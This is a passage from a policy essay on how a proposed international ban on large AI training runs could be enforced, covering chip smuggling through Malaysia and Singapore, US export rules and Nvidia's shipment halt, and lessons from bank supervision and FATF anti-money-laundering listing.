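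The permit rule has two large gaps, which Teoh describes in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). Nobody needs a licence to import AI chips into Malaysia, and data centres don't have to tell the government who their users are. Officials could stop a shipment on its way out, but the rule gave them no register of the chips already in the country, the first thing MIRI's draft would require.

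The second gap matters because a Chinese company can use a chip without moving it. In June 2025 Malaysia was checking a *Wall Street Journal* report, relayed by Fortune (2025), that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of data and planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres, then take the models home. No chip would have crossed the border, so no one would have needed a permit. American rules at the time also generally allowed Chinese customers to use chips abroad.

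Malaysia had a strong financial reason to leave the second gap open. According to Teoh, data centres accounted for RM95.8 billion, or 43.9 per cent, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4 per cent in 2021. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Requiring exit permits for chips barely affects these data centres, because they want to keep their chips, but requiring them to name their users might drive away half their business.

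The American chip manufacturer Nvidia requires the cloud companies it works with to provide some information about their customers, and it limits Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services they offer. Nvidia was therefore entitled to know more than the Malaysian government about who used some Malaysian data centres.

### Thirty servers at the airport

The permit rule led to seizures. On 15 October 2026 customs officers inspected a shipment in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million. The shipping documents described them as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The servers were on their way from one Asian country to another. Customs linked them to a syndicate that it blames for five smuggling attempts, including one in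 June in which officers seized 72 servers.

This is a success for a rule little more than a year old. The chips were neither made nor used in Malaysia, so without the rule on transit, customs would have had much less reason to hold them. If each server contained eight chips, as ordinary AI servers do, the October shipment held 240. If the chips were about as fast as H100s, that is 15 times the size at which MIRI's draft would require a cluster to be declared. On MIRI's figures, 240 H100s would need 48 days to reach the draft's limit on training runs. The chips from both seizures, about 800 in total, would need two weeks.

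It is harder to know what share of the traffic these seizures represent. One clue is a mismatch in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to the summary in *Geopolitics of AI* by the research institute Epoch AI. Two countries' trade statistics rarely match, since customs offices value and classify goods differently, but a gap of $3.2 billion is large. At the October price per server, the two seizures of 2026 were worth about $41 million.

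That comparison is a little unfair to Malaysian customs, because most of the two years came before the permit rule and smuggling through Malaysia may have fallen since. The method is promising for enforcing a ban because it needs no inspectors and no help from the host country. But it works only if one of the two countries keeps honest records, and here that seems to have been the country receiving the goods.

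### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The main estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated and raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China, where reselling these chips is legal, by the number of chips each might handle. After allowing for chips that bypass these sellers, it got a median of 700,000.

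The methods rely on some of the same press reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. The first method also depends heavily on a guess about what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

Two earlier estimates are lower, though the ranges of all three overlap. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, produced one, and an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk produced the other by extending the CNAS figure to 2025. The table gives Epoch AI's conversion of all three into H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

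| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The evidence is thin. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". C4ADS (2026), a non-profit, searched trade records for restricted Nvidia chips shipped through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It found 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, hardly more than Malaysian customs seized in one day. C4ADS counted only chips named in those records and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the traffic.

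Even the low end of Epoch AI's range would be a serious problem for a ban, because it would be enough for 290 clusters of 1,000 chips. Epoch AI counts only chips that physically entered China, so its estimate excludes the training that Chinese companies did in Malaysian data centres.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

The largest open question in Malaysia concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that rents out computing power from Malaysian data centres. By November 2025, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia counted the equipment at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips.

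The missing 50,000 chips are not proof of smuggling. Some may have been in storage or on their way to a site, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. C4ADS could not clearly establish who ultimately owns the company, but found that its owners may have ties to China. It would have been much easier to tell whether any chips were diverted if Malaysia had kept a register that recorded each one on arrival and again when it was installed.

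In November 2026 the allegations drew new attention, and the Malaysian government quickly changed its position. On 10 November, Teoh reports, the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later his ministry denied that it had cleared the company. It described its officials' visits to data centres where the firm was a tenant as routine monitoring, and was also asking customs whether any of the imported chips had left the country. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there was no indication they had. By 19 November Malaysia had announced a review under its own law, as Alhadjri and Zain report in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

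These statements don't make clear whether the ministry was unable to check or chose not to. Either would explain why it was still asking customs such a basic question 16 months after the permit rule began. Megaspeed has announced an audit of its own inventory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, but few people will trust a company's count of its own chips unless someone else can repeat it.

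Cooperation between governments was also poor. Anwar said that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. Singapore had investigated Megaspeed and other companies in 2025, and it complained on 12 November that it had "received limited information or assistance" from its American counterparts. American investigators may have been protecting their own case, since some of the information Singapore wanted concerned Super Micro, an American server maker. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro and two others with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia.

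### Charges over 917 servers

Singapore had more success with a separate case, which began with an anonymous tip about servers that might contain Nvidia chips. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that investigators found servers from Dell and Super Micro had gone to companies in Singapore and then on to Malaysia. Prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 and four companies in July 2026, by which time the authorities had seized assets worth S$56 million. On 13 November 2026 a fifth person faced 41 charges. Two companies linked to him had allegedly bought 917 servers in 41 transactions, and each transaction led to one charge. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). None of the charges in the case has been proven.

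The charges, for fraud and handling its proceeds, rest on false statements made in buying the servers. Singapore's ministers had promised to act, "in accordance with Singapore laws", against companies that use deception to evade export controls. But a buyer who told no lies might not have committed fraud, so a ban would require each country to make the forbidden conduct itself a crime.

The case was also slow. One of the world's most capable states, starting from a tip, took more than a year and a half to charge the fifth defendant. At eight chips each, 917 servers would hold more than 7,000 chips. If those were H100s in a single cluster, they could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two days. MIRI's draft would give a government ten days to find a cluster of that size. The prosecutions may well deter other dealers, but they would have come far too late to stop anyone from training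 a model.

### Eleven American officers

The United States also sends its own people to check where its goods end up. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, has eleven export control officers abroad, according to its *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* page. Only one is based in Singapore, and that office also covers Malaysia and Australia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Officers stationed abroad did about 88 per cent of the checks, nearly 150 each, or about three a week. They have to cover every kind of controlled item, from machine tools to chemicals, so they can have spent only part of their time on AI chips. Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export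 Control Officers at BIS* (2025) reported that a member of Congress proposed in July 2025 to raise the number of officers to at least 20.

*Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the number of enforcement posts at BIS grew from 171 to 247 between 2013 and 2024, but that BIS had done no comprehensive long-term workforce planning since 2016. BIS says it is now adding enforcement staff rapidly. It helped investigate the Super Micro case, in which the indictment covers servers worth about 200 times as much as those Malaysia seized in October. So a few American investigators can achieve a great deal when they have a case, but eleven officers cannot routinely count the chips in Southeast Asia's data centres. The body that MIRI proposes would need far more staff on the ground.

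### The American rule of November 2026

A new American rule came into force on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) describes it as an attempt by the Commerce Department to look tough after reports that the department had ignored smuggling. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

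Exporters now need a US licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States. For Malaysia, this is in effect the import licence it lacked, except that American officials decide who gets one.

The rule also restricts remote access, which Malaysia's permit never touched. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as a "total processing performance" of 12 million. To get a chip's score, one multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation:

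2,000 × 8 = 16,000 for an H100

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s

The rule adds up the computing power of data centres that work together, but a Chinese company could still rent 750 H100s, 47 times the threshold in MIRI's draft, without triggering it. By MIRI's figures, a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. The rule's threshold would be much too high for a ban, though it may make sense for slowing China's AI industry.

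Data centres and exporters must now investigate their customers, including who owns them. This fills the other gap in Malaysian law, at least for chips subject to American export controls. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to keep serving them.

The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also warns governments that countries which "tolerate evasion" may face import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower standing in the American export control system.

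### Nvidia stops shipping

A week after the rule took effect, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Super Micro then told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply.

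If the report is right, one company's halt did in a few days what no customs service could have done, without having to find any smugglers or rely on the four governments. But the halt also stopped honest buyers, and it is too early to know how much it has reduced smuggling.

Nvidia's earlier record gives less reason to rely on a manufacturer acting alone. Nvidia already had its limit on Chinese customers and inspected some sites, yet Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of its hardware. In another case that Epoch AI describes, a broker ordered $120 million of equipment, an order so large that Nvidia staff had to visit the site to check that it was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips in that order as smuggled. Nvidia earns money from every sale and seems to have stopped selling only when American law made it risky to continue.

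The power therefore lay mainly with the supplier's government, which could act through the manufacturer and through banks. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled even before the rule appeared, and one said that "no lender will touch you" once the United States starts an investigation. Malaysia had been reluctant to question its data centres' customers for fear of losing investment, but by mid-November that reluctance was itself putting investment at risk.

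A ban could work through the same few manufacturers, but its controls would be only as effective as the supplier government was willing to make them. Smugglers took hundreds of thousands of these chips to China during years when the United States had authority over them.

Stopping sales does nothing about the chips already delivered. Unless chips can report their own location, someone has to visit the buildings, count the servers and find out who is using them. In Malaysia, that person would be either a Malaysian official, who has no right under current rules to a list of users, or the American officer in Singapore, if Malaysia grants access.

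## Bank supervision: strong rules, captured regulators

Bank supervisors already have the right, which Malaysian officials lack, to enter a private company, read its records and learn who its customers are. Poor countries have bank supervisors too, so banking shows what can happen when a weak state takes on wide powers over a few wealthy firms.

A bank supervisor's main task is to make sure banks could survive their losses. Banks lend out other people's money, so the supervisor makes them keep some capital, which is the owners' money and absorbs losses first. It also makes them set money aside when loans go bad. Its staff check this by reading the accounts and examining loans. If they find trouble, the supervisor can often stop dividends or replace the managers.

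Supervising banks is much like monitoring data centres. There are few firms to watch (Pakistan had 91 domestic banks around 2000), but their records are technical. A loan the borrower never intends to repay can look sound until the payments stop, much as a forbidden training run can look like a permitted one. Banks can usually pay people who understand these records more than the state can. Bank owners also tend to know people in government, as the owner of a large data centre in a poor country probably would.

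Supervising banks is easier than enforcing an AI ban in one way. Unlike a secret training run, a bank has depositors, and they notice when lending to the wrong people eventually leaves it short of cash.

### Why governments adopted the Basel standards

The international rules for banks come from the Basel Committee, a group of regulators from 28 jurisdictions that include the main financial centres. The Bank of England's Andrew Haldane wrote that under its first standard, Basel I (1988), "a competent clerk" could work out a bank's required capital on the back of an envelope. Under Basel II (2004), a large bank might need more than 200 million calculations to do this. Basel III followed between 2010 and 2017.

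The Committee wrote these later standards for huge international banks, and the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) advised countries with few supervisors to get the basics right first. Many adopted parts of the newer standards anyway. In 2015, 26 of 45 surveyed low- and lower-middle-income countries were applying at least one of the 22 components, though only five were applying ten or more.

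Jones (2020), in *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries*, set out to explain this with case studies of eleven countries and regions and more than 200 interviews. Making banks safer was rarely the main reason. Some politicians wanted to attract foreign investors, some large banks wanted to expand abroad and needed to reassure regulators there, and some regulators followed their foreign colleagues. Iran's central bank governor promised to adopt the latest standards three days after sanctions ended in January 2016. South Korea and Taiwan had adopted Basel I largely because their regulators feared that foreign markets would otherwise shut out their banks, according to Chey (2007), in *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?*

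A government might join an AI ban for similar reasons, to get chips or a better reputation. Other governments could easily check whether it had passed the right laws, but checking whether it enforced them would be much harder. Jones's project had the same difficulty with banks. It could compare national rules with the Basel text line by line, but it had to rely on interviews and other qualitative evidence to judge enforcement.

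Vietnam is her project's clearest example of mock compliance. From 2006 its central bank strongly endorsed Basel I and published a plan to reach Basel II by 2010. A banking crisis followed from 2008 to 2012. Politicians lost interest in strict rules, and the Global Economic Governance Programme's *Vietnam* describes what remained as "nothing more than mock compliance". After 2014 the economy recovered, and politicians, regulators and banks all came to favour what the case study calls "a more genuine implementation" of Basel II. This is the project's closest evidence of substantive compliance in Vietnam, but it concerns what these groups wanted more than how the banks behaved. Still, the change came within one country in a few years, which suggests that Vietnam failed earlier partly because it lacked the will to comply.

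Something similar had happened in East Asia after the 1997 financial crisis. In *Governing finance*, Walter found varying degrees of mock compliance in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand, which were all under intense foreign pressure to adopt Western financial rules. Real compliance would have been very costly for the private sector, where families owned many of the firms, and governments found it politically difficult to impose.

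Pressure can make the problem worse. Dafe and Engebretsen (2023) compared Vietnam with Angola, Nigeria and Tanzania and found that mock compliance lasts partly because open refusal is so damaging. MIRI's draft treaty would also make open refusal very damaging, because it would embargo chips to countries that don't join.

### Loans to politicians in Pakistan

Economists can sometimes measure political influence over banks directly. *Do Lenders Favor Politically Connected Firms?* (Khwaja and Mian, 2005) uses records of every corporate loan in Pakistan from 1996 to 2002, covering more than 90,000 firms. It counts a firm as politically connected if one of its directors had the same full name as a candidate in the 1993 or 1997 national or provincial elections. Connected firms borrowed 45 per cent more than comparable firms and had default rates about 50 per cent higher.

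All of this favouritism came from government-owned banks. Their loans to connected firms had a default rate 11 percentage points higher than their other loans, while private banks had almost no difference between the two. To check whether connected firms just needed more credit, Khwaja and Mian also looked at firms that borrowed from both kinds of bank. Government banks generally made larger loans than private ones, and the gap was 29 per cent wider if the firm had a politician on its board. The gap widened again when that politician won an election.

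Government banks with an explicit social purpose, such as lending to farmers, showed no political bias, so concern for the public good does not explain the risky lending by other government banks. Name matching makes mistakes, but these would tend to hide a real difference. Khwaja and Mian estimate that politically biased lending costs 0.3 to 1.9 per cent of GDP a year, though the upper figure depends on rougher assumptions about wasted investment.

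Politicians influenced lending through loan officers' careers. The government appointed the chairman, president and board of each of its banks, and the board controlled appointments and dismissals. A loan officer who refused a politician risked a transfer, and one who helped might get a promotion. Politicians didn't have to change any rules to do this. Government and private banks were subject to the same regulations, which were in line with the Basel standards.

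This is evidence about captured lenders, and the supervisor may have been honest. But the data came from the supervisor, the State Bank of Pakistan, which is the country's central bank. It kept a register of loans, defaults and the names of each borrower's directors, which commercial banks used every day to check new customers. Anyone at the central bank with a list of election candidates could have repeated much of Khwaja and Mian's analysis. Yet the favoured lending continued, and banks recovered on average only 8.6 per cent of the money in default. In October 1999, after the army had seized power, the central bank moved to freeze the accounts of thousands of politicians. So a country could have an accurate register of AI chips and still fail to act on it.

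Private ownership is not a reliable protection either. Research published by the World Bank found that private banks in Mexico traded loans for political favours, which added about 1.6 per cent to their annual net income.

### Powers and disclosure in 37 countries

If supervisors fail to act, one remedy is to give them more power. Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2005), in *Bank Supervision and Corruption in Lending*, tested whether that helps. They used a 1999 survey in which more than 2,500 firms in 37 countries rated how much of an obstacle corrupt bank officials were to their business, from 1 (no obstacle) to 4 (a major obstacle). The average rating was 1.03 in Canada and 3.14 in Thailand.

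They compared these answers with two indices of each country's rules. One combined 14 yes-or-no questions about the supervisor's powers, such as whether it could suspend dividends or remove directors. The other covered private monitoring, meaning whether the rules help and encourage outsiders to watch banks. It included audits by international firms and legal liability for directors who publish false information. After allowing for differences between firms and economies, Beck and colleagues estimated how the share of firms reporting a major obstacle would change if a country moved from the bottom quarter of an index to the top quarter:

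| Index | At the 25th percentile | At the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's powers | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| Private monitoring | 11.1% | 4.9% |

Corruption in lending tended to be higher where supervisors were powerful and lower where banks were forced to disclose information. Beck and colleagues take this as qualified support for the theory of capture, in which officials use their powers to steer loans to their friends.

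The result for powers is fragile. Countries with strong supervisors on paper also tended to have weak courts and inefficient governments, and once Beck and colleagues controlled for either of these, the link between powers and corruption was no longer statistically significant. Corruption could also lead to wide powers, either because corrupt countries hand them out or because a scandal leads parliament to pass a tough law. To address this, Beck and colleagues predicted each country's rules from its latitude, ethnic diversity and years of independence, and the link reappeared. But these factors could all affect corruption in other ways, so the result does little to show that the powers caused it.

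The index also measures what the law allows officials to do, which may have little relation to what they can do in practice. Singapore, whose regulators are not generally considered weak, had the lowest score of all the countries, and the United States had the highest.

The study does undermine the belief that wider legal powers will by themselves reduce corruption in banking. Greater powers were not associated with significantly less corruption in any of the tests, even in countries with good courts. With only 37 countries, though, the tests could have missed a modest benefit.

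The result for disclosure is sturdier, since it survived the same controls, but it comes with a condition that matters a great deal for weak states. Beck and colleagues let the effect of private monitoring vary with the rule of law and found that

effect on corruption = 1.38 − 0.34 × *R*

where *R* is the country's rule-of-law score plus five, and a negative result means less corruption. The effect turns negative once *R* passes about 4.1. Kenya, Guatemala and Nigeria were below that point. In those three countries and the next twelve, the effect was too small to tell apart from zero, and only in the 22 with the strongest rule of law did disclosure clearly help. An investor who reads that a bank is lending to its owner's cousins can do little about it if no court will hear the case. The index also gives credit for having no deposit insurance, which makes depositors more careful, so disclosure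 may not deserve all the credit.

### Bangladesh before and after August 2024

Bangladesh's central bank, Bangladesh Bank, had the legal power to act against bad bank owners well before it made much use of it. The Bank Company Act of 1991 lets it dissolve a bank's board for up to two years, according to Naya Diganta's *বহাল থাকবে ব্যাংকের বাতিল পর্ষদ*, a newspaper report from August 2026. Five Islamic banks nevertheless deteriorated until they could not repay their depositors.

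It is harder to establish who knew how weak the banks were. Officials with access to the loan files presumably knew something, but probably nobody knew the full extent. In August 2026, two years after the clean-up began, Naya Diganta's *কাঠামো বদলেছে, কিন্তু সঙ্কট কাটেনি* reported that the weak banks' true losses were still not fully known.

The clean-up began because mass protests forced out Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina's government in August 2024. Within days, the central bank's governor, Abdur Rouf Talukder, resigned after protests by bank employees. The interim government replaced him with Ahsan Mansur, a former IMF economist, as Central Banking's *Former IMF economist to be next Bangladesh Bank governor* reported. Mansur restructured weak banks, replaced board members and tightened supervision, according to Dhaka Tribune's *Ahsan H Mansur removed as Bangladesh Bank governor* (2026).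 The interim government also issued an ordinance on failing banks and began to merge the five Islamic banks into one, Sammilito Islami Bank. The merger may have needed the ordinance, but the old Act already allowed the central bank to remove directors.

Mansur's term was due to run until August 2028. Hasan's *Shock ouster of BB governor* reports that the Bangladesh Nationalist Party won the next election and that in February 2026 its government replaced him with the head of a sweater manufacturer. An economist told The Daily Star's *Abrupt ouster of Mansur as governor draws sharp criticism* that the government could do this because the finance minister still chose the governor, as parliament had not yet passed a planned law to give the central bank more autonomy.

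The new government also turned the ordinance into an Act and added Section 18(a), which let people who had owned shares in a failed bank apply to get them back. Critics said this could return the banks to the people who had run them before the collapse. Parliament repealed the section on 9 September 2026. The finance minister said this was because nobody had met its strict conditions, but BSS's *JS passes Bank Resolution (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026) reports that the decision followed the criticism.

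It is not clear whether the new leadership is captured. A governor from the garment industry may have conflicts of interest, since garment companies borrow from banks, but the government has continued the merger. Khan (2026), writing for the Bangladeshi news site Arthosuchak, reported in August that the central bank's administrators had left the five banks and that ordinary customers could use the merged bank again from 1 September. Bad loans, however, had not fallen. The case does show that the supervisor's conduct depended heavily on who chose the governor. An agency that polices AI chips could likewise go from strict to passive when the minister changes, even if its staff and the law stay the same.

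### What a chip inspector could sell

In a country where officials take bribes, some would sell favourable use of each power that MIRI's draft gives the national agency. An inspector could leave a cluster off the register or warn its owner before a search. A bribe of one per cent of the price of 1,000 H100s would be about $310,000, many years' pay for an inspector in a poor country. Wider powers would also attract politicians' attention. A minister who can have inspectors transferred, as Pakistani politicians could with loan officers, in practice controls how inspectors use their powers.

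The comparison with banking is imperfect because a corrupt bank supervisor can arrange loans for friends year after year, whereas a chip inspector can mostly just cause trouble or look away. An inspector also needs some powers to be useful, such as the power to enter a locked building. The banking evidence is a reason to be careful about which powers a weak regulator gets and who can dismiss its staff.

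A government can reduce the danger by giving officials less to decide. MIRI's draft already does some of this by leaving approval of large training runs to foreign inspectors. The national agency could then have little more to do than count chips and report the total. Counting chips is closer to Basel I than to Basel II, so it suits a country with few engineers. An official could still sell a false count, but an auditor with the manufacturer's delivery records could catch it. People can also get around a simple rule, for instance by keeping each cluster just below the threshold. Basel I had a similar weakness, and critics complained that it hardly distinguished safe loans from risky ones.

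The other remedy is to show the register to outsiders. Beck and colleagues' evidence suggests that showing it to local citizens or investors would do little in countries with weak courts. But foreign governments and chip makers don't need a local court. If the numbers look wrong, they can stop the next shipment, as Nvidia reportedly did in Southeast Asia within days of the new American rule. Disclosure may therefore work better for chips than it did for loans, although nobody has tested this. Owners would object that a public list of sites helps thieves and competitors. Giving the details only to other parties to the treaty might address that objection.

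Outsiders would also have to be willing to act on what they read. A supplier government may not want to cut off an ally, and a manufacturer may not want to lose a customer. Pakistan's bank supervisor had the names and the defaults on file for years, but nobody there had both a reason to use them and a job that politicians could not take away.

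## Money-laundering rules: compliance under threat of blacklisting

Foreign banks lose money if they trust a country whose regulators neglect their work, and no politician in that country can dismiss the banks. International rules against money laundering, which means passing off the proceeds of crime as honest income, rely on this incentive and independence. The rules have led nearly every government to pass laws that many of them had not planned to pass.

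### Forty recommendations and two sets of scores

The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. By 2022 its members were 37 countries and territories and two regional organisations, which together accounted for about 85 per cent of world GDP. Most other governments belong to one of nine regional bodies, through which they have promised to follow the FATF's rules, which they did not write.

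The rules are 40 recommendations that are not legally binding. Under them, a government should, among other things, criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, require banks to check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments, and be able to find out who really owns a company.

Experts from other governments visit each country and give it 40 scores for its laws, one for each recommendation, and 11 for effectiveness, according to FATF's (2022) review of its own results. The effectiveness scores, which few international organisations attempt, cover matters such as whether supervisors do their jobs and whether courts convict anyone. Both scales have four grades, and the top two count as satisfactory.

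Bad scores can lead to a formal review. A country qualifies if it fails 20 of the 40 recommendations or three of the six most important ones. It also qualifies if it scores "low" on six of the 11 outcomes, or "low" or "moderate" on nine, with at least two of them "low". The FATF can pass over very small economies, since one of its criteria for giving a country priority is a money supply above $5 billion. A country under review gets an action plan and some time. If it is too slow, the FATF puts it on the "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix their problems. The "black list" is for the worst cases, and the FATF has asked governments to take countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

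### How a list without penalties does harm

Grey-listing carries no sanctions. The political scientist Julia Morse explains in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) why governments fear it anyway.

Regulators in London and New York require their banks to know their customers and to look harder at the risky ones. Failing to do so is expensive, and Standard Chartered had to pay $1.1 billion for laundering and sanctions breaches. But the rules let each bank decide who is risky. Banks therefore build scoring models in which the customer's country is a main input, and the FATF's list is a clear signal that is easy to include.

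Once the FATF lists a country, foreign banks ask more questions about payments to and from it, so the payments take longer and cost more. Banks that earn little there may close the accounts through which local banks send money abroad. This hurts exporters and families who live on money from relatives overseas. Local banks then press their government for more regulation, which they seldom do otherwise. In the Philippines, foreign bank lending hardly changed after the first listing but fell steeply when the FATF threatened a worse one, and the companies that handle remittances became important advocates of reform.

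Morse's main evidence concerns laws against financing terrorism. About 20 countries had strong laws in 2009, and more than 100 did by 2015. The FATF began its present listing system in 2010. None of the countries it later listed had a strong law in 2009, compared with about 20 per cent of the others. Almost all the listed countries had one within five years of being listed, while unlisted countries had only about a 25 per cent chance of passing one in the same length of time. Germany and Brazil took longer to pass one than some of the listed countries did.

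The gap partly reflects how the list works. A law on terrorist financing is one of the six most important recommendations, so a country without one would have found it hard to get off the list. But Morse also finds that the countries where cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest, as one would expect if the pressure came from banks.

It is less certain how much money a listed country loses. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the IMF paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, found a large fall in capital inflows. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, compared flows around each listing with a statistical model's predictions based on economic conditions, and looked for a sudden change on the date the listing was published. They estimate that inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, with the fall concentrated in emerging and developing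 economies. When a country leaves the list, it recovers only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, probably because banks are slower to reopen relationships than to close them.

Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge that results depend on which countries a study includes and how it defines a listing, and several older studies they review found little or no effect. One of the more detailed studies, which used monthly data on messages between banks, found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments but did not consistently send fewer.

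How much a country would actually lose from blacklisting may not matter much for getting laws passed. Finance ministers act on the harm they expect, so a threat could work if they believe it, even if most banks would have done nothing in response to a blacklisting.

### Good laws, poor results

The FATF's review covers the 120 countries and territories that it and its regional partners had evaluated by December 2021. The table shows the average share of satisfactory scores.

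| | Law | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All | 76% | 21% |

The figure for law had been 36 per cent in 2012, so countries had improved their laws a great deal. For the rule on company ownership, 52 per cent had adequate laws and only 9 per cent applied them effectively, both below average. Just 10 per cent effectively supervised the banks and other businesses that are supposed to watch for dirty money.

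Many governments seem to prepare for inspections at the last minute. Each country is supposed to study its own risks and then base its policies on what it finds. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had finished this study less than a year before the inspectors arrived, which left little time to act on it. The FATF itself complains of a "tick box" approach. Some of this is mock compliance, and some is probably late work by a few overstretched officials.

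Outside the FATF's own membership, the average country had satisfactory scores on only one or two of the 11 outcomes. A country with that record qualifies for review if two of its other scores are "low". The FATF could therefore list a large part of the world for poor effectiveness, and the pressure on any one government depends on which countries it chooses and what it accepts as progress. By 2022 it had publicly named more than 80 countries and territories, and more than 60 of them had made the changes it asked for and left the process.

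A new round of evaluations, which began in late 2025 and puts more weight on effectiveness, will take nearly six years.

The political scientist J. C. Sharman was harsher in *The Money Laundry* (2011), arguing that poor countries had adopted costly systems because of outside pressure, with little sign that they reduced crime. His argument is hard to refute because nobody has good data on how much money criminals launder. The FATF concedes that governments recover only a tiny fraction of criminal proceeds. Morse finds that countries with strong laws on terrorist financing go on to have fewer and less deadly attacks, but she points out that a government worried enough to pass such a law is probably taking other measures against terrorism too.

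To comply, every country needs a financial intelligence unit to read banks' reports, as well as supervisors and specialised investigators. Morse gives the example of Fiji, whose government might reasonably say that it has little financial crime and better uses for its officials. In a country where few people can read a set of accounts, each one who works on the FATF's action plan is unavailable for tax work or bank supervision.

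### Seven thousand e-mails from people who did not exist

Sharman and two colleagues then directly tested the rule on shell companies, which are companies with no real business of their own. Most are legal and harmless, but one whose owner nobody can trace is very useful for hiding bribes or evading sanctions. The FATF requires that the authorities be able to find the owner. In practice this depends on the agents who set up companies for a fee, because in most countries nobody else would ask for the customer's passport.

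Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 e-mails to 3,773 of these agents in 182 countries (*Global Shell Games*, 2012). Each consultant said he wanted a company, mentioned tax, liability and confidentiality, and asked which identity documents he would need. The researchers found the agents through internet searches, so the least visible ones are probably missing. They bought no companies, and they estimate that each reply took an agent three to five minutes.

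The researchers randomly assigned the versions of the e-mail. In the baseline version, the customer came from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Other versions added a mention of the FATF's rule, a mention of the rule and the penalties for breaking it, or an offer to pay extra for confidentiality. Two more changed the customer. In one, he worked on government contracts in a very corrupt country, such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea. In the other, he came from a country that people associate with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.

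An agent followed the rule if it asked for a certified copy of a photo identity document. The table shows the main results as shares of all e-mails, excluding the separate American sample. The remaining agents asked for weaker proof or refused the business.

| Version of the e-mail | Asked for no identification | Asked for certified identification | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
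| Mentions the FATF rule | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Mentions the rule and penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Offers extra money | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
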